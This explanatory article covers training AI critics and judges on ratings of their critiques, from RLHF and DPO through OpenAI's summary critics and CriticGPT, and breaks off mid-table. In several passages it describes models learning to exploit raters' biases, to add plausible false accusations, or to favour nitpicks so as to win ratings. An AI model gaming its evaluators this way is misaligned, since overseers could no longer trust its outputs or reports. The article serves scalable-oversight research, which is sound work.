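# Training AI evaluators on ratings of their critiques and judgments

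## What it means to train a model on ratings of its evaluations

Language models learn from large bodies of text to predict how a text continues. Developers mostly train them to produce work such as answers, summaries or code, but also to assess such work. An *evaluator* is any model that assesses someone else's work. A *critic* is an evaluator that writes critiques, which are texts that name problems in an answer. A *judge* gives a verdict, either a score or a choice between two answers, usually after written reasoning. A *verifier* decides whether a solution or proof is correct and lists its errors.

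One way to train an evaluator is to rate its assessments. Developers collect several critiques or verdicts on the same piece of work, have a person or another model decide which are better, and adjust the evaluator to produce more like those. The person or model that decides is the *meta-evaluator*; some authors write "meta-judge" or "meta-verifier" when it is a model. In 2024, OpenAI described CriticGPT, a model trained this way to critique computer code. Almost all of the method comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly.

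### RLHF, first with answers and then with critiques

RLHF suits tasks where people can tell a better attempt from a worse one but can't write down a formula for success. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They started with a model already trained to imitate human demonstrations on about 13,000 prompts, then followed four steps.

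1. **Sample answers.** The model generated between four and nine answers to each prompt.
2. **Compare them.** A hired labeler ranked the answers. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 *preference pairs*, each consisting of two outputs for the same input with one marked better.
3. **Fit a reward model.** A second network, the *reward model*, took a prompt and an answer and returned a single number. Training pushed that number up for the preferred answer in each pair and down for the other.
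4. **Optimize the policy.** The *policy* is the model in training. It answered further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty grew as the policy drifted from its starting point, because a reward model is a stand-in for human opinion and a policy that strays too far can collect high scores for answers people would dislike.

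Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. In the ratings behind this result, two labelers agreed on a comparison about 73% of the time. Reward models correctly predicted about 70% of the choices made by labelers whose ratings were not in their training data.

Developers train a critic with the same four steps, but the input is now a question together with an answer to it, and the output is a critique of that answer. The critic writes several critiques, the meta-evaluator compares them, a reward model learns to predict the comparisons, and reinforcement learning makes the critic more likely to write critiques that score well. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) followed this pattern for CriticGPT in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* and deliberately kept their methods close to those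 behind ChatGPT. In this setup, the evaluator is the policy. When an evaluator that is already trained supplies the rewards, the policy is instead the model that writes the answers.

The reward model needs a rule that connects its scores to the meta-evaluator's choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical formula for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of critiques A and B, then

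P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to the score of every critique of the same answer would change nothing. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the negative logarithm of the probability given to each choice. This loss is about 0.05 when the reward model scores the chosen critique three points above the other, and about 3.05 when it scores it three points below, so confident mistakes have the most effect on training.

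The formula assumes that every critique has a single underlying strength and that the choices reflect it with some noise. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this a useful approximation that often works well. The assumption is fairly strong for critiques, because a critique can be good in one respect and bad in another.

### Training on the pairs directly

Fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it takes a lot of compute and can be unstable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that avoids both steps. DPO has the same goal as RLHF, which is to earn high reward without drifting far from a reference model, normally the policy as it stood before this stage. Each reward function has one best policy under that goal, and one can recover the reward from that policy. The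 reward of an output equals β·log(π(output) / π_ref(output)) plus a term that depends only on the input. Here π and π_ref are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to the output, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. Two critiques of the same answer share the input-only term, so it cancels in the pairwise formula and the policy's own probabilities can replace the reward model. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred critique relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the current model has the two in the wrong order.

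DPO needs only a file of preference pairs and a copy of the reference model, which makes it attractive for training judges. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys several systems that build pairs of judgments and train on them with DPO. In plain DPO, however, the pairs are fixed in advance, and an earlier or different model often wrote them, so the policy gets no feedback on what it would write now. Lambert gives this as one proposed reason why DPO's best performance may be lower than that of methods that rate fresh outputs during training.

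### An answer, two critiques and a rating

It is easy to lose track of who is assessing what, and a small invented example may help. Suppose a user asks for a Python function that returns a list without its negative numbers, and a model answers with this:

```python
def remove_negatives(numbers):
    for x in numbers:
        if x < 0:
            numbers.remove(x)
    return numbers
```

The function has a serious bug, although it looks right. Deleting an item during the loop shifts the later items forward by one place, so the loop skips the next one. The function correctly returns [3, 4] for the list [3, -1, 4], but it returns [-2, 3] for [-1, -2, 3].

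A critic produces two critiques.

- **Critique A:** "Removing items during the loop makes it skip elements, so [-1, -2, 3] comes back as [-2, 3]. The function also crashes on an empty list."
- **Critique B:** "The variable name `x` is not descriptive. The function has no type hints."

A meta-evaluator then reads the request, the code and both critiques, and marks A as better. The critic learns from that mark.

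| Level | Input | Output | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Question | Answer | The function |
| Evaluation | Question and answer | Critique or verdict | Critiques A and B |
| Rating of the evaluation | Question, answer and evaluations | Score or preference | "A is better than B" |

OpenAI's earlier work on critics used the same layout. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) defined one task that takes a question and returns an answer, another that takes a question and an answer and returns a critique, and another that takes the question, answer and critique and returns yes or no for whether the critique is valid and helpful.

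The verdict in favor of A is not obvious, because A's second sentence is false: on an empty list, the loop never runs and the function returns the empty list. A reported fault that does not exist is called a *hallucinated problem*. B does better on the share of claims that are true (two of two, against one of two for A), while A does better on the share of serious bugs found (one of one, against none for B). McAleese and colleagues pose the same puzzle, comparing a critique that pairs a serious bug with a false claim to one that lists minor quibbles. In response, they had raters score several attributes separately as well as give an overall rating.

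Separate scores show the disagreement but don't resolve it, because reinforcement learning needs a single number to maximize. Somebody has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each real bug, and the sensible number depends on the reader. A programmer who tests each point will lose a minute on the empty list and fix the bug. An automatic system that acts on every comment without checking might add needless code for the empty list, and a reader who has caught several false alarms may stop reading the critiques. The reward model learns whatever trade-off the rating instructions contain, and the critic learns it from the reward model.

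The problem is worse if the meta-evaluator does not notice that the claim about empty lists is false. Critique A then seems to report two serious bugs, and the rating rewards the false claim along with the true one. Over thousands of such pairs, a critic could learn that adding another plausible accusation raises its rating.

### Where the ratings come from

People are the obvious source of ratings, but their ratings are slow and costly to collect. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a rating by a strong model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while model data has low noise and high bias. Noise tends to average out as ratings accumulate, but bias does not. If a model rater always favors the longer critique, training on more of its ratings will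 only strengthen that preference.

Model ratings still appeal to developers who need many of them. The rater can be a separate model or the evaluator itself in another role. Silva and colleagues also describe a variant without explicit ratings, in which the developer samples many judgments of the same answer from one judge, finds the most common score, and treats the judgments that gave it as the better ones. If the judge makes the same mistake most of the time, this method treats the mistaken judgments as better.

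The remaining source is a result that a program can check. Saunders and colleagues built small tasks that allowed this, such as adding two six-digit numbers. A valid critique named a wrong digit and gave its correct value, so a few lines of code could confirm it without a human rater. More often, the program checks only the verdict. The evaluator then receives an *outcome reward*, which depends only on whether its final verdict matches a known label, such as "this solution is incorrect". A verifier that correctly rejected the function above but falsely claimed that it crashes on an empty list would still receive the full reward. A *critique reward* scores the written critique itself, but this again requires a human or model rater.

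Developers can also combine the sources. If they already know of an error in an answer (a *reference bug*), the rater still has to read the critiques, but part of the job is simply to check whether each one mentions that error. CriticGPT's developers paid contractors to insert bugs for this purpose.

### Why developers want evaluators, and what the method assumes

The more urgent reason for training evaluators is that human raters miss errors. A rater who tried `remove_negatives` on one list might well approve it, and ordinary RLHF would then reward the policy for buggy code. Saunders and colleagues warn that a model trained under careless checking may learn to give answers that look good to the rater but are flawed in ways that exploit the rater's biases. More careful raters would help for a time, but McAleese and colleagues expect that even seasoned experts will eventually be unable to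 assess models' outputs reliably. They present critics as a way to help people notice more errors. This is one approach to *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising models on tasks that people find hard to evaluate.

The other reason is that reinforcement learning needs a large supply of rewards. A policy in training generates far more answers than a team of people could read, and many tasks have no answer key, so a judge can supply the rewards instead. Some judges are *generative reward models*, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, whereas an ordinary reward model returns only a number. Some developers may not need to train a judge. Lambert observes that published training recipes have made little use of purpose-built judges. He advises most developers to rely on leading general models unless the task involves a lot of private information, because the companies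 behind those models already train them extensively for judging. That is sound advice for developers who can use another company's model, but the companies that build those models still have to work out how to train the skill.

Training on ratings of evaluations assumes that an evaluation is easier to check than the work it evaluates. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, made the corresponding assumption for ordinary reward models: for many tasks people care about, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the correct behavior. "Easier" can mean requiring less labor or fewer insights. Saunders and colleagues call a version of this a key assumption of their approach and give the example that verifying a bug in code is easier than finding one. In the buggy function, spotting the fault takes some knowledge of how Python keeps its place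 in a list, whereas checking critique A's first sentence takes one run of the code on [-1, -2, 3]. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, propose two hypotheses to test, that critiquing a critique is easier than writing the critique, and that the pattern continues at each further level. They compare this to a manager who reviews subordinates' assessments without going through all the underlying detail.

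Leike and colleagues noted an exception for yes-or-no outputs, which may be no easier to check than to work out afresh. Asking for an explanation as well restores the advantage, because an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. A bare verdict of "incorrect" is a yes-or-no output, which is a good reason to have evaluators write out their critiques even when only the verdict will be used.

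Even with a written critique, the assumption is more plausible for false claims than for omissions. A meta-evaluator can test a critique's claims one at a time, but to confirm that the critique left nothing out, it must repeat the critic's search of the work. Both of critique B's claims are correct, so a rater who saw only critique B, and had no reference bug to compare it with, would have little reason to mark it down.

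## OpenAI's 2022 summary critics, trained on human-written critiques

In June 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI presented models that critique short summaries. McAleese and colleagues later called that project the closest predecessor of their own work on CriticGPT. The 2022 models learned by imitating critiques that people had written. People also rated tens of thousands of the models' own critiques, but the developers used those ratings to pick the better critiques after the model had written them, not for reinforcement learning.

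### Five tasks for one model

The underlying task was topic-based summarization, in which a summary covers only one aspect of a text. One of the texts is a short story about a quiet king who never gives anyone orders. The narrator ends by thanking "Minecraft Steve", so the kingdom is inside a video game. The model's summary of the story's setting missed this.

| Task | Input | Output | In the Minecraft story |
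|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Passage and question | Summary | A medieval kingdom with a good and active king |
| Critiqueability | The above and an answer | Yes or no: does the answer have flaws? | Yes |
| Critique | The same | A text that names a flaw | "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." |
| Helpfulness | The above and a critique | Yes or no: is the critique valid and helpful? | Yes |
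| Refinement | The same | A new answer | A medieval kingdom "in the video game Minecraft" |

The developers trained a single model on all of these tasks together, using supervised learning on human examples. Because the summarizer and the critic were the same network, they expected the critic to be able to identify any mistake that the summarizer "knows about".

OpenAI collected the data in three rounds. Labelers first wrote over 6,000 topical questions with summaries, on more than 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. A model trained on these then wrote its own summaries, which labelers critiqued. Each critique had to make one specific point and carry a severity rating from "minor" to "critical", and a summary that received no critique counted as flawless. In the last round, the newly trained critic wrote 8 to 16 critiques of each summary, and labelers marked which were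 valid and helpful. This round, which is human meta-evaluation, was the largest of the three. The training set contained 15,277 critiques of topic-based summaries and 41,724 helpfulness labels.

### What the helpfulness labels did

During training, only the human-written part of each example counted toward the loss. In a helpfulness example, that part was a single "yes" or "no", and the critique was input. Training on a "no" therefore taught the model to recognize a poor critique, but did not directly train it to stop writing such critiques.

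The labels had their effect later, through the *helpfulness score*, which is the probability the model gives to "yes" for a critique divided by its combined probability for "yes" and "no". The developers could sample eight critiques, score them and keep the highest-scoring one, a procedure called best-of-N selection. For the Minecraft summary, a randomly drawn critique only stated that the story takes place in a Minecraft kingdom. The best of eight, shown in the table, pointed out what the summary lacked. Each led to a refinement that mentioned Minecraft.

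Selecting the critique seems to have mattered more in general than it did there. Refinements based on a critique appeared to beat refinements without one only when the critique was chosen by its helpfulness score, and small models gained little or nothing either way. Even for large models the advantage is uncertain, because writing eight refinements without a critique and keeping the best may have worked better. Later developers rewarded critics for the revisions that followed their critiques, as in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

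The labels were noisy. One summary described a story only as being about "a world with an eighth day", and two critiques of it suggested mentioning a group called the Transitioners. The critique that the answer "could mention" them is labeled "helpful", but the critique that it "should mention" them is not. Across the project, labelers agreed on comparisons of critiques about 75% of the time, no more often than on comparisons of summaries. This counts slightly against the assumption that critiques are easier to judge than the work they evaluate, although summaries this short are not hard to judge.

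Labelers also ranked the helpful critiques from best to worst. One would need such rankings to train a reward model for critiques, but the developers never used them.

### Whether the critiques helped people find flaws

To test the critics, Saunders and colleagues gave labelers a question and a summary and told them to write as many different critiques as they could, reading only as much of the passage as they needed. There was no time limit. The passages were longer than those in training so that help would make more of a difference. In the baseline condition, labelers worked alone. In the assisted condition, they also saw eight model critiques, minus duplicates, sorted by helpfulness score and shown with their scores.

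Each question came with three summaries. The model wrote one, and a labeler wrote both an honest one and a misleading one with a flaw meant to be hard to spot. Six other labelers, none of whom had seen the passage before, each critiqued one summary, with or without the model's critiques to help them. A critique counted if the labeler wrote it or clicked a button to adopt one of the model's. Labelers who had help adopted most of their critiques from the model and edited only 15.3% of those.

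Assisted labelers found about 50% more critiques than labelers working alone. On model-written summaries, assistance increased how often labelers found something to criticize from 54% to 78% of the time and lowered their average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The largest increases were in minor critiques and in complaints about missing information, but assisted labelers also reported more major and critical flaws.

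A higher count is weak evidence by itself, because someone who sees eight ready-made critiques may accept a few bad ones. The misleading summaries allow a better test because their writers had recorded the planted flaw. The writers checked whether the other labelers had found this reference bug and judged whether each of the remaining critiques was valid.

| Misleading summaries | Without help | With help |
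|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Valid critiques that were also new | 0.18 | 0.24 |

Saunders and colleagues describe the first row as a 50% increase in how often the planted flaws were found, although going from 27% to 45% is an increase of two-thirds. Each figure has a standard error of five percentage points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. The difference in the last row is small enough to be noise. The share of valid critiques hardly changed, which is good evidence that labelers were not just accepting whatever the model offered.

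Some of the published samples show how model critiques helped labelers. One misleading summary stated that Azerbaijan's Ministry of Internal Affairs was responsible for preventing crimes by judges, which the text does not support. The unassisted labeler missed this error and complained only that the summary left out other responsibilities, while the assisted labeler adopted a model critique that identified it. Another summary listed duties of the Isle of Man Treasury without mentioning that they were only a minority of the total. Neither labeler noticed, and the one model critique that the assisted labeler adopted was about something else. These are single cases, but one would expect both people and critics to miss this kind of omission.

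Extra time does not seem to explain the result. In an earlier trial, labelers averaged 0.74 critiques per summary without help and 1.31 when shown eight model critiques, and took about 6.3 minutes either way. In the commentary *AI written critiques help humans notice flaws*, a former colleague of the team still found the control for time unsatisfying. The commentator considered the planted flaws the cleanest test. They thought the work was promising, but not yet a convincing demonstration that the approach would work for alignment in practice.

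OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), that summarization is not difficult for people, who need only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary. The results may not carry over to work that people struggle to judge. The main experiment supports the claim that model critiques help people notice flaws, but it leaves open whether they lead to better training data, because RLHF needs comparisons between answers rather than lists of flaws. OpenAI had first tried using critiques to help labelers compare answers, treating the combined opinion of five unassisted people as correct. Human-written critiques produced a statistically significant improvement, but the improvement from model-written critiques was small and within the noise.

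### Telling that an answer is bad and saying why

A model might detect that an answer is poor without being able to explain the problem to a person. Saunders and colleagues call the difference between these abilities the discriminator-critique gap. It matters for oversight because a bare verdict is harder to check than a stated flaw. *RealCritic* (2025) shows that a benchmark that graded critiques by their verdicts rated some low-quality critiques as good.

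The gap is hard to measure directly because one ability produces a yes or no and the other produces text. OpenAI therefore used each ability to choose between answers and compared the quality of the choices.

1. The model writes two answers to the same question.
2. To measure discrimination, the experimenters keep the answer with the lower critiqueability score, which is the model's estimate of the chance that the answer has a flaw.
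3. To measure critiquing, the model writes a critique of each answer and a person judges how valid and severe it is. The experimenters keep the answer with the less serious critique.
4. Labelers compare the chosen answers with ordinary answers from the same model.

Choosing at random would win half of these comparisons. A perfect choice between two answers would win 75% if the ordinary answer comes from the same pair. Half the time the chosen answer and the ordinary one would be the same, which counts as half a win, and the rest of the time the better answer would win. With N answers to choose from, the maximum win rate is 1 − 1/(2N). The gap is the win rate of discrimination minus that of critiquing, so win rates of 60% and 55% would mean a gap of five percentage points.

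Both answers in this design respond to the same question, so a discriminator can't score well merely by noticing that some questions are hard, and the experimenters don't have to adjust for larger models making fewer mistakes. They also measured a simpler gap, between producing a good answer and recognizing one, which later work calls the generation-verification gap. *The Future of Facts* (2026) separates at least three kinds of this gap, because recalling a fact, solving a computational problem and producing something of aesthetic value differ in how one can verify the result.

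The discriminator-critique gap also varied by task. It was positive for summaries and for a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, but negative for adding six-digit numbers and for a set of reading-comprehension questions. A negative gap means the model explained flaws better than it detected them. This likely happens because a person (or, on the synthetic tasks, a program) discards invalid critiques in the third step of the measurement. The model can guess at a flaw and have the guess checked, while the discriminator gets no such help.

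For summaries, the gap between models' discrimination and their critiques stayed roughly constant as models grew. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own answers, even though those answers were harder to fault, but their discrimination improved too. The gap may have shrunk with scale on most of the synthetic tasks, but it grew on reading comprehension. Showing a person eight critiques of each summary instead of one narrowed the gap but didn't close it. This evidence is rough because the five models had different pre-training data, which makes "scale" hard to define, and because the labelers who supplied the correct answers for summaries were the same kind of people who had missed most of the planted flaws.

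Saunders and colleagues conclude that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they can't or don't put into critiques. That is reasonable, but a positive gap does not prove it. As they point out, a discriminator might recognize a particular labeler's writing style and predict that this person's summaries often draw critiques, without detecting any flaw. CriticGPT's developers later looked at the gap again and left it to future work.

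### What imitation leaves out

Training a critic to imitate people does not reward it for doing better than they do, and the 2022 critics did worse. On summaries with known flaws, labelers found critiques from these models helpful more often than critiques from models trained in the style of InstructGPT, but substantially less often than critiques by people. Saunders and colleagues list the lack of reinforcement learning as a limitation and note that their model is unlikely to produce a critique that no labeler would have written.

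Ratings could in principle remove that limit, because people can often confirm a flaw they would never have found. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a common security vulnerability that nobody has discovered. No human-written critique mentions it, so a critic can't learn about it by imitation. But if the critic happened to point it out, a programmer might be able to verify it, and rewarding verified flaws would make such critiques more common. Best-of-N selection captures only part of this benefit. It requires extra samples every time, and it can't find a good critique among eight if the critic never writes one.

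The helpfulness labels would have been a poor reward without changes, though. They recorded whether a critique was valid and helpful, but not how much the flaw mattered, and labelers accepted a correction of "principals" to "principles" as helpful. In one test, the developers used the helpfulness score of the best critique to tell honest summaries from misleading ones. Accuracy rose with the number of critiques sampled but leveled off below that of the plain critiqueability score. The developers suspected that the helpfulness score ranked nitpicks above severe problems. A critic trained to maximize it might have learned to point out typos instead of serious flaws.

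## How CriticGPT was trained on human ratings of critiques

OpenAI presented CriticGPT in June 2024. It was trained with reinforcement learning on people's ratings of critiques, a step the 2022 project had left out, and it critiqued code instead of short summaries. McAleese and colleagues chose code partly because buggy code from language models was already a practical problem, and partly because people can settle whether a reported bug is real more easily than whether a complaint about an open-ended conversation is valid.

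Almost all of the examples came from the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. The developers kept responses in which at least half of the lines were Python, then treated the largest code block in each as the answer and discarded the rest. Each critique consisted of comments attached to passages quoted from the code.

In one published sample, the user wanted a function that opens a file but refuses any file outside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's full path began with `/safedir`. CriticGPT quoted that line and warned that a user could get past the check with a similarly named directory or a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another location. The warning is correct, since `/safedir-old/passwords.txt` also begins with `/safedir`. In the same critique, CriticGPT objected that the code opened files only for reading, although the user had not asked to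 write to them. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the critique overstates how serious its lesser points are.

### Planting the bugs

Much of the training data began with tampering, which is what McAleese and colleagues call a step that ordinary RLHF does not have. A contractor took code that ChatGPT had written, inserted subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had just caught it in a code review. The contractors came from the pool that OpenAI used for training ChatGPT and reported a median of five years' experience with Python.

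Here is an invented example. Suppose ChatGPT wrote a correct version of the function that removes negative numbers from a list:

```python
def remove_negatives(numbers):
    return [x for x in numbers if x >= 0]
```

The contractor changes `>=` to `>` and writes: "The condition also removes zeros, which are not negative. For [0, 5] the function returns [5]." The altered code still looks reasonable and works on most lists.

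Contractors also had a critic to test their bugs against. The developers asked them to sample three critiques of the altered code and confirm that at least one missed the bug. The developers did not strictly enforce this rule, but they found that collecting bugs this way made the bugs noticeably subtler and harder for both researchers and critics to find. They updated the contractors' critic twice during collection, so contractors wrote many of the bugs to get past ChatGPT and many others to get past an early version of CriticGPT.

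The rule mostly removes bugs that the critic hardly ever misses. If the critic catches a bug with probability p on each attempt, all three critiques catch it with probability p³, so the bug passes the test with probability 1 − p³. A bug that the critic catches half the time passes in 87.5% of tests, and one that it catches 90% of the time still passes in 27%. The rule may be about right for training, because raters learn little about the difference between two critiques when both catch the bug. Three critiques include both a hit and a miss 75% of the time when the catch rate is 50%, but only 14% of the time when it is 95%.

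Another concern was that editing might leave traces, which a critic could learn to recognize without understanding what was wrong with the code. The developers trained classifiers to tell altered code from untouched code and found that small models struggled to do so, which makes obvious traces unlikely.

### Rating four critiques at a time

After planting the bugs, the contractor compared four critiques of the altered code. Models wrote three, and the fourth, which the developers called the gold critique, consisted of the contractor's own descriptions of the bugs. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) explains that the same person did both tasks because someone who has just inserted a bug can easily tell whether a critique caught it.

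Contractors saw all four critiques together, because people rate more consistently within one comparison than across separate ones. The form did not show who wrote each critique, but contractors presumably recognized their own. They usually rated their own critiques higher than an independent rater did, although they occasionally marked a model's critique as more helpful or more comprehensive than their own.

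The form had six questions, each answered on a scale from 1 to 7. The last column of the table shows how a contractor might rate an invented critique of the altered function: "The condition `x > 0` removes zeros as well as negative numbers. The function also fails if the list contains decimals." The claim about decimals is false.

| Question | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 7 | Invented rating |
|---|---|---|---|
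| Did the critique point out the planted bug? | Definitely missed it | Definitely included it | 7 |
| Did it miss any clear and severe problems? | Missed some | Mentioned all | 7 |
| Does it contain at least one nitpick? | No | Yes | 1 |
| Does it contain at least one fake problem? | No | Yes | 7 |
| How concise is it? | Very wordy | Very concise | 6 |
| How good is it overall, relative to the others? | The worst | The best | 5 |

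On every question except the last, a 4 meant "I'm unsure". If the contractor had planted several bugs, they answered the first question for each one. They also wrote an explanation of their ratings, and a more experienced reviewer checked a random sample of the work, covering 14% of the median contractor's tasks.

For the questions about nitpicks and fake problems, contractors rated only how sure they were that the critique contained at least one, so a critique with one false claim and a critique with five can both receive a 7. The number of false claims could affect only the overall rating, which the reward model learned from. The developers told contractors to favor critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise and that avoided nitpicks. The published form gives no weights for these qualities, so in practice each contractor decided how many false alarms to accept in exchange for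 a real bug.

McAleese and colleagues report the size of the data set in tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. Dividing their totals by their average lengths gives about 7,300 altered answers, each with three model critiques and one human critique, and about 5,700 unaltered answers, each with four model critiques. By this estimate, altered code made up only 56% of the answers, although they describe it as the large majority of their training data.

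In the same figures, the gold critiques averaged 126 tokens, against 310 for the model critiques of altered code. Since contractors tended to overrate their own critiques, the reward model may have learned to favor short critiques somewhat more than independent raters would have.

### Why the developers planted bugs

McAleese and colleagues collected some data by sampling ChatGPT's code, sampling critiques of it and asking people which critiques were better. This method was simpler, but they give four reasons for not relying on it.

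Style affects people's preferences, so a well-written critique can win a comparison without finding anything important, which makes the critic look better than it is. Raters may also struggle to check obscure claims. In the `/safedir` sample, for instance, a rater needs to know that Python's function for computing a full path does not follow symbolic links. Raters may also fail to notice an important problem that all of the critiques missed. Many of ChatGPT's answers contain no severe problem, and a critic learns little about finding serious bugs from critiques of sound code.

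Planting bugs helps raters identify missed bugs more reliably than invented ones. It guarantees that most of the code contains something worth finding, and it tells raters which bug a critique should mention. It should also reduce the influence of style, because a polished critique that misses the bug is obviously flawed. But it does little to help raters check obscure claims. A contractor who knows that the altered function drops zeros still has to work out whether it fails on decimals, and such claims can be much harder to check in real code.

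A planted bug can also draw attention away from other faults. ChatGPT's original code may already have contained a bug, and a critique that found it but missed the planted one would score badly on the first question. The question about severe omissions would offset that low score only if the contractor recognized the original bug as real.

The developers edited ChatGPT's answers rather than use an existing collection of buggy programs, because people wrote most such programs and their code differs from a language model's. Apart from the inserted bug, the edited answers stayed close to the code the critic would be used on. Editing also suited the longer-term aim of a method for open-ended tasks where no test can establish whether an answer is right. Jan Leike, who managed the team, had made this case a year earlier in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). He argued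 that one can make an answer worse without knowing how good it is, so the method can work on tasks of any difficulty.

The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, objected that someone still has to tell real flaws from things that merely look like flaws. If people can't, a model trained on the altered answers will learn what seems wrong to people. Leike replied that people can check the stated reason why the altered version is worse, and that this is much easier than finding the flaw. He also conceded that "ground truth" was too strong a term for the result. The objection matters little for CriticGPT, because anyone can run the altered function on [0, 5]. It would matter more for an essay or a research proposal, where the person planting a flaw might be wrong about whether it is one.

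#### Making planted bugs more natural

The more immediate weakness is that the bugs contractors plant differ from the mistakes ChatGPT makes by itself. A critic trained on planted bugs will learn most about the kinds contractors think of. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk he gave after leaving OpenAI, Leike (2024) warned that the choice of planted flaws "matters a lot" and that it is quite difficult to make them natural. McAleese and colleagues name this as a key limitation and suggest training models to plant the bugs instead, but left that to future work.

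Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later did this for mathematical reasoning in *SPC*. They trained one model to turn a correct step of a solution into an incorrect one, and another, the critic, to judge whether steps were correct. To confirm that an altered step did damage, they had a separate model finish the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. They accepted the alteration only if at least 75% of the attempts from the original step succeeded and every attempt from the altered step failed. The model that planted the error earned a reward of +1 if the critic missed it and −1 if the critic caught it, and the critic received the opposite. This method needs no contractors, but nobody rates what the critic writes. The check also requires knowing whether a final answer is correct, so it does not transfer easily to the open-ended tasks that McAleese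 and colleagues had in mind.

Bugs planted by a model can still be artificial. *ATGen* (2025), which concerns models that write tests for code, warns that training on deliberately engineered bugs could teach a model to detect artificial flaws instead of realistic ones. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes a way to get more realistic bugs. One agent injects bugs into software, another tries to repair them, and the developers reuse the failed repairs as new bugs. Nobody planned these mistakes, so they should look more like the ones that arise in ordinary work. The agent that injects bugs also incurs a penalty when the other agent's success rate is very high or very low. CriticGPT's one-in-three rule was similarly meant to discourage bugs that were too easy, but it did not discourage bugs that were too hard, as this penalty does.

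### From ratings to a trained critic

The reward model learned to predict how contractors ranked the critiques overall. OpenAI collected the comparisons over several months, using critics of different sizes and from different stages of the project, and merged them into one training set. McAleese and colleagues then added as many comparisons of ordinary ChatGPT answers as their computing budget allowed, and tuned the mixture for the best performance on held-out critiques. The ChatGPT data probably helped because a model that can already tell good code from bad can more easily learn to judge whether a criticism of code is justified.

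The reward model has a harder task than the contractors did. The contractors were given a description of the bug, but the reward model, once trained, has to score critiques of new code that has no such description, so it must estimate from the code whether a complaint is true and whether it matters. Planting bugs made the training labels more reliable, but a convincing false claim can still earn a high score if the reward model fails to detect that it is false.

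OpenAI then used PPO, the algorithm used for InstructGPT, to train the critic against this reward model. The prompts for this stage came from the reward model's training set, and all asked for a critique.

To learn how much this training added, the developers compared CriticGPT with ChatGPT prompted to write critiques, keeping much of the setup the same.

| | CriticGPT | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point of policy and reward model | A GPT-4 checkpoint | The same checkpoint |
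| Method | RLHF with PPO | Similar |
| Prompt when writing critiques | Shared | Shared |
| Human feedback | Ratings of critiques, plus ChatGPT data for the reward model | Ordinary ChatGPT data |
| Compute for fine-tuning | Less | More |

The difference in compute favored ChatGPT. To match CriticGPT more closely, the developers trained another version of ChatGPT on part of its usual data, with a training length and settings more like CriticGPT's. The comparison favored CriticGPT in other respects. Leike called it somewhat unfair because the contractors had specific instructions about what makes a good critique, which ChatGPT did not exactly follow. The developers had adjusted the shared prompt by hand to get ChatGPT to use the required format, but a format is easier to convey in a prompt than preferences learned from thousands of ratings.

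### Force Sampling Beam Search

A trained critic can write one critique of each answer, but McAleese and colleagues got longer and more complete critiques by adding a search they call Force Sampling Beam Search. A beam search extends several partial texts side by side and keeps only the most promising. "Force" means making the critic begin another comment when it might otherwise have stopped.

The search method depends on the format of the critiques. Each comment follows a *highlight*, a passage quoted from the code, and each highlight opens with three backticks. McAleese and colleagues describe the search in five steps.

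1. The program starts a critique with the three backticks, so the critic has to quote a passage from the code and comment on it. The critic writes four versions.
2. The reward model scores the four versions, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program reopens each of these two critiques. It removes the signal that ends the text, deletes the last paragraph if it contains no highlight, and adds three more backticks. The critic then writes four continuations of each.
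4. The program repeats the scoring, selection and continuation until it has completed four rounds.
5. From all the critiques written in all rounds, the program chooses the one with the highest value of

reward score + bonus × number of highlights

The first round yields four critiques. Each of the other three rounds extends two critiques in four ways, which yields eight more. The total is 4 + 3 × 8 = 28, which McAleese and colleagues write as 4 × [2 × (4 − 1) + 1]. Critiques from the early rounds remain candidates, so the search can still return a short critique if adding comments produced worse ones.

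The developer fixes the bonus in advance, and its size determines how much less reward a longer critique can have than a shorter one and still be selected. Suppose the search produced these three critiques, with invented scores.

| Critique | Highlights | Reward score | Total with bonus 0.1 | Total with bonus 0.5 | Total with bonus 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
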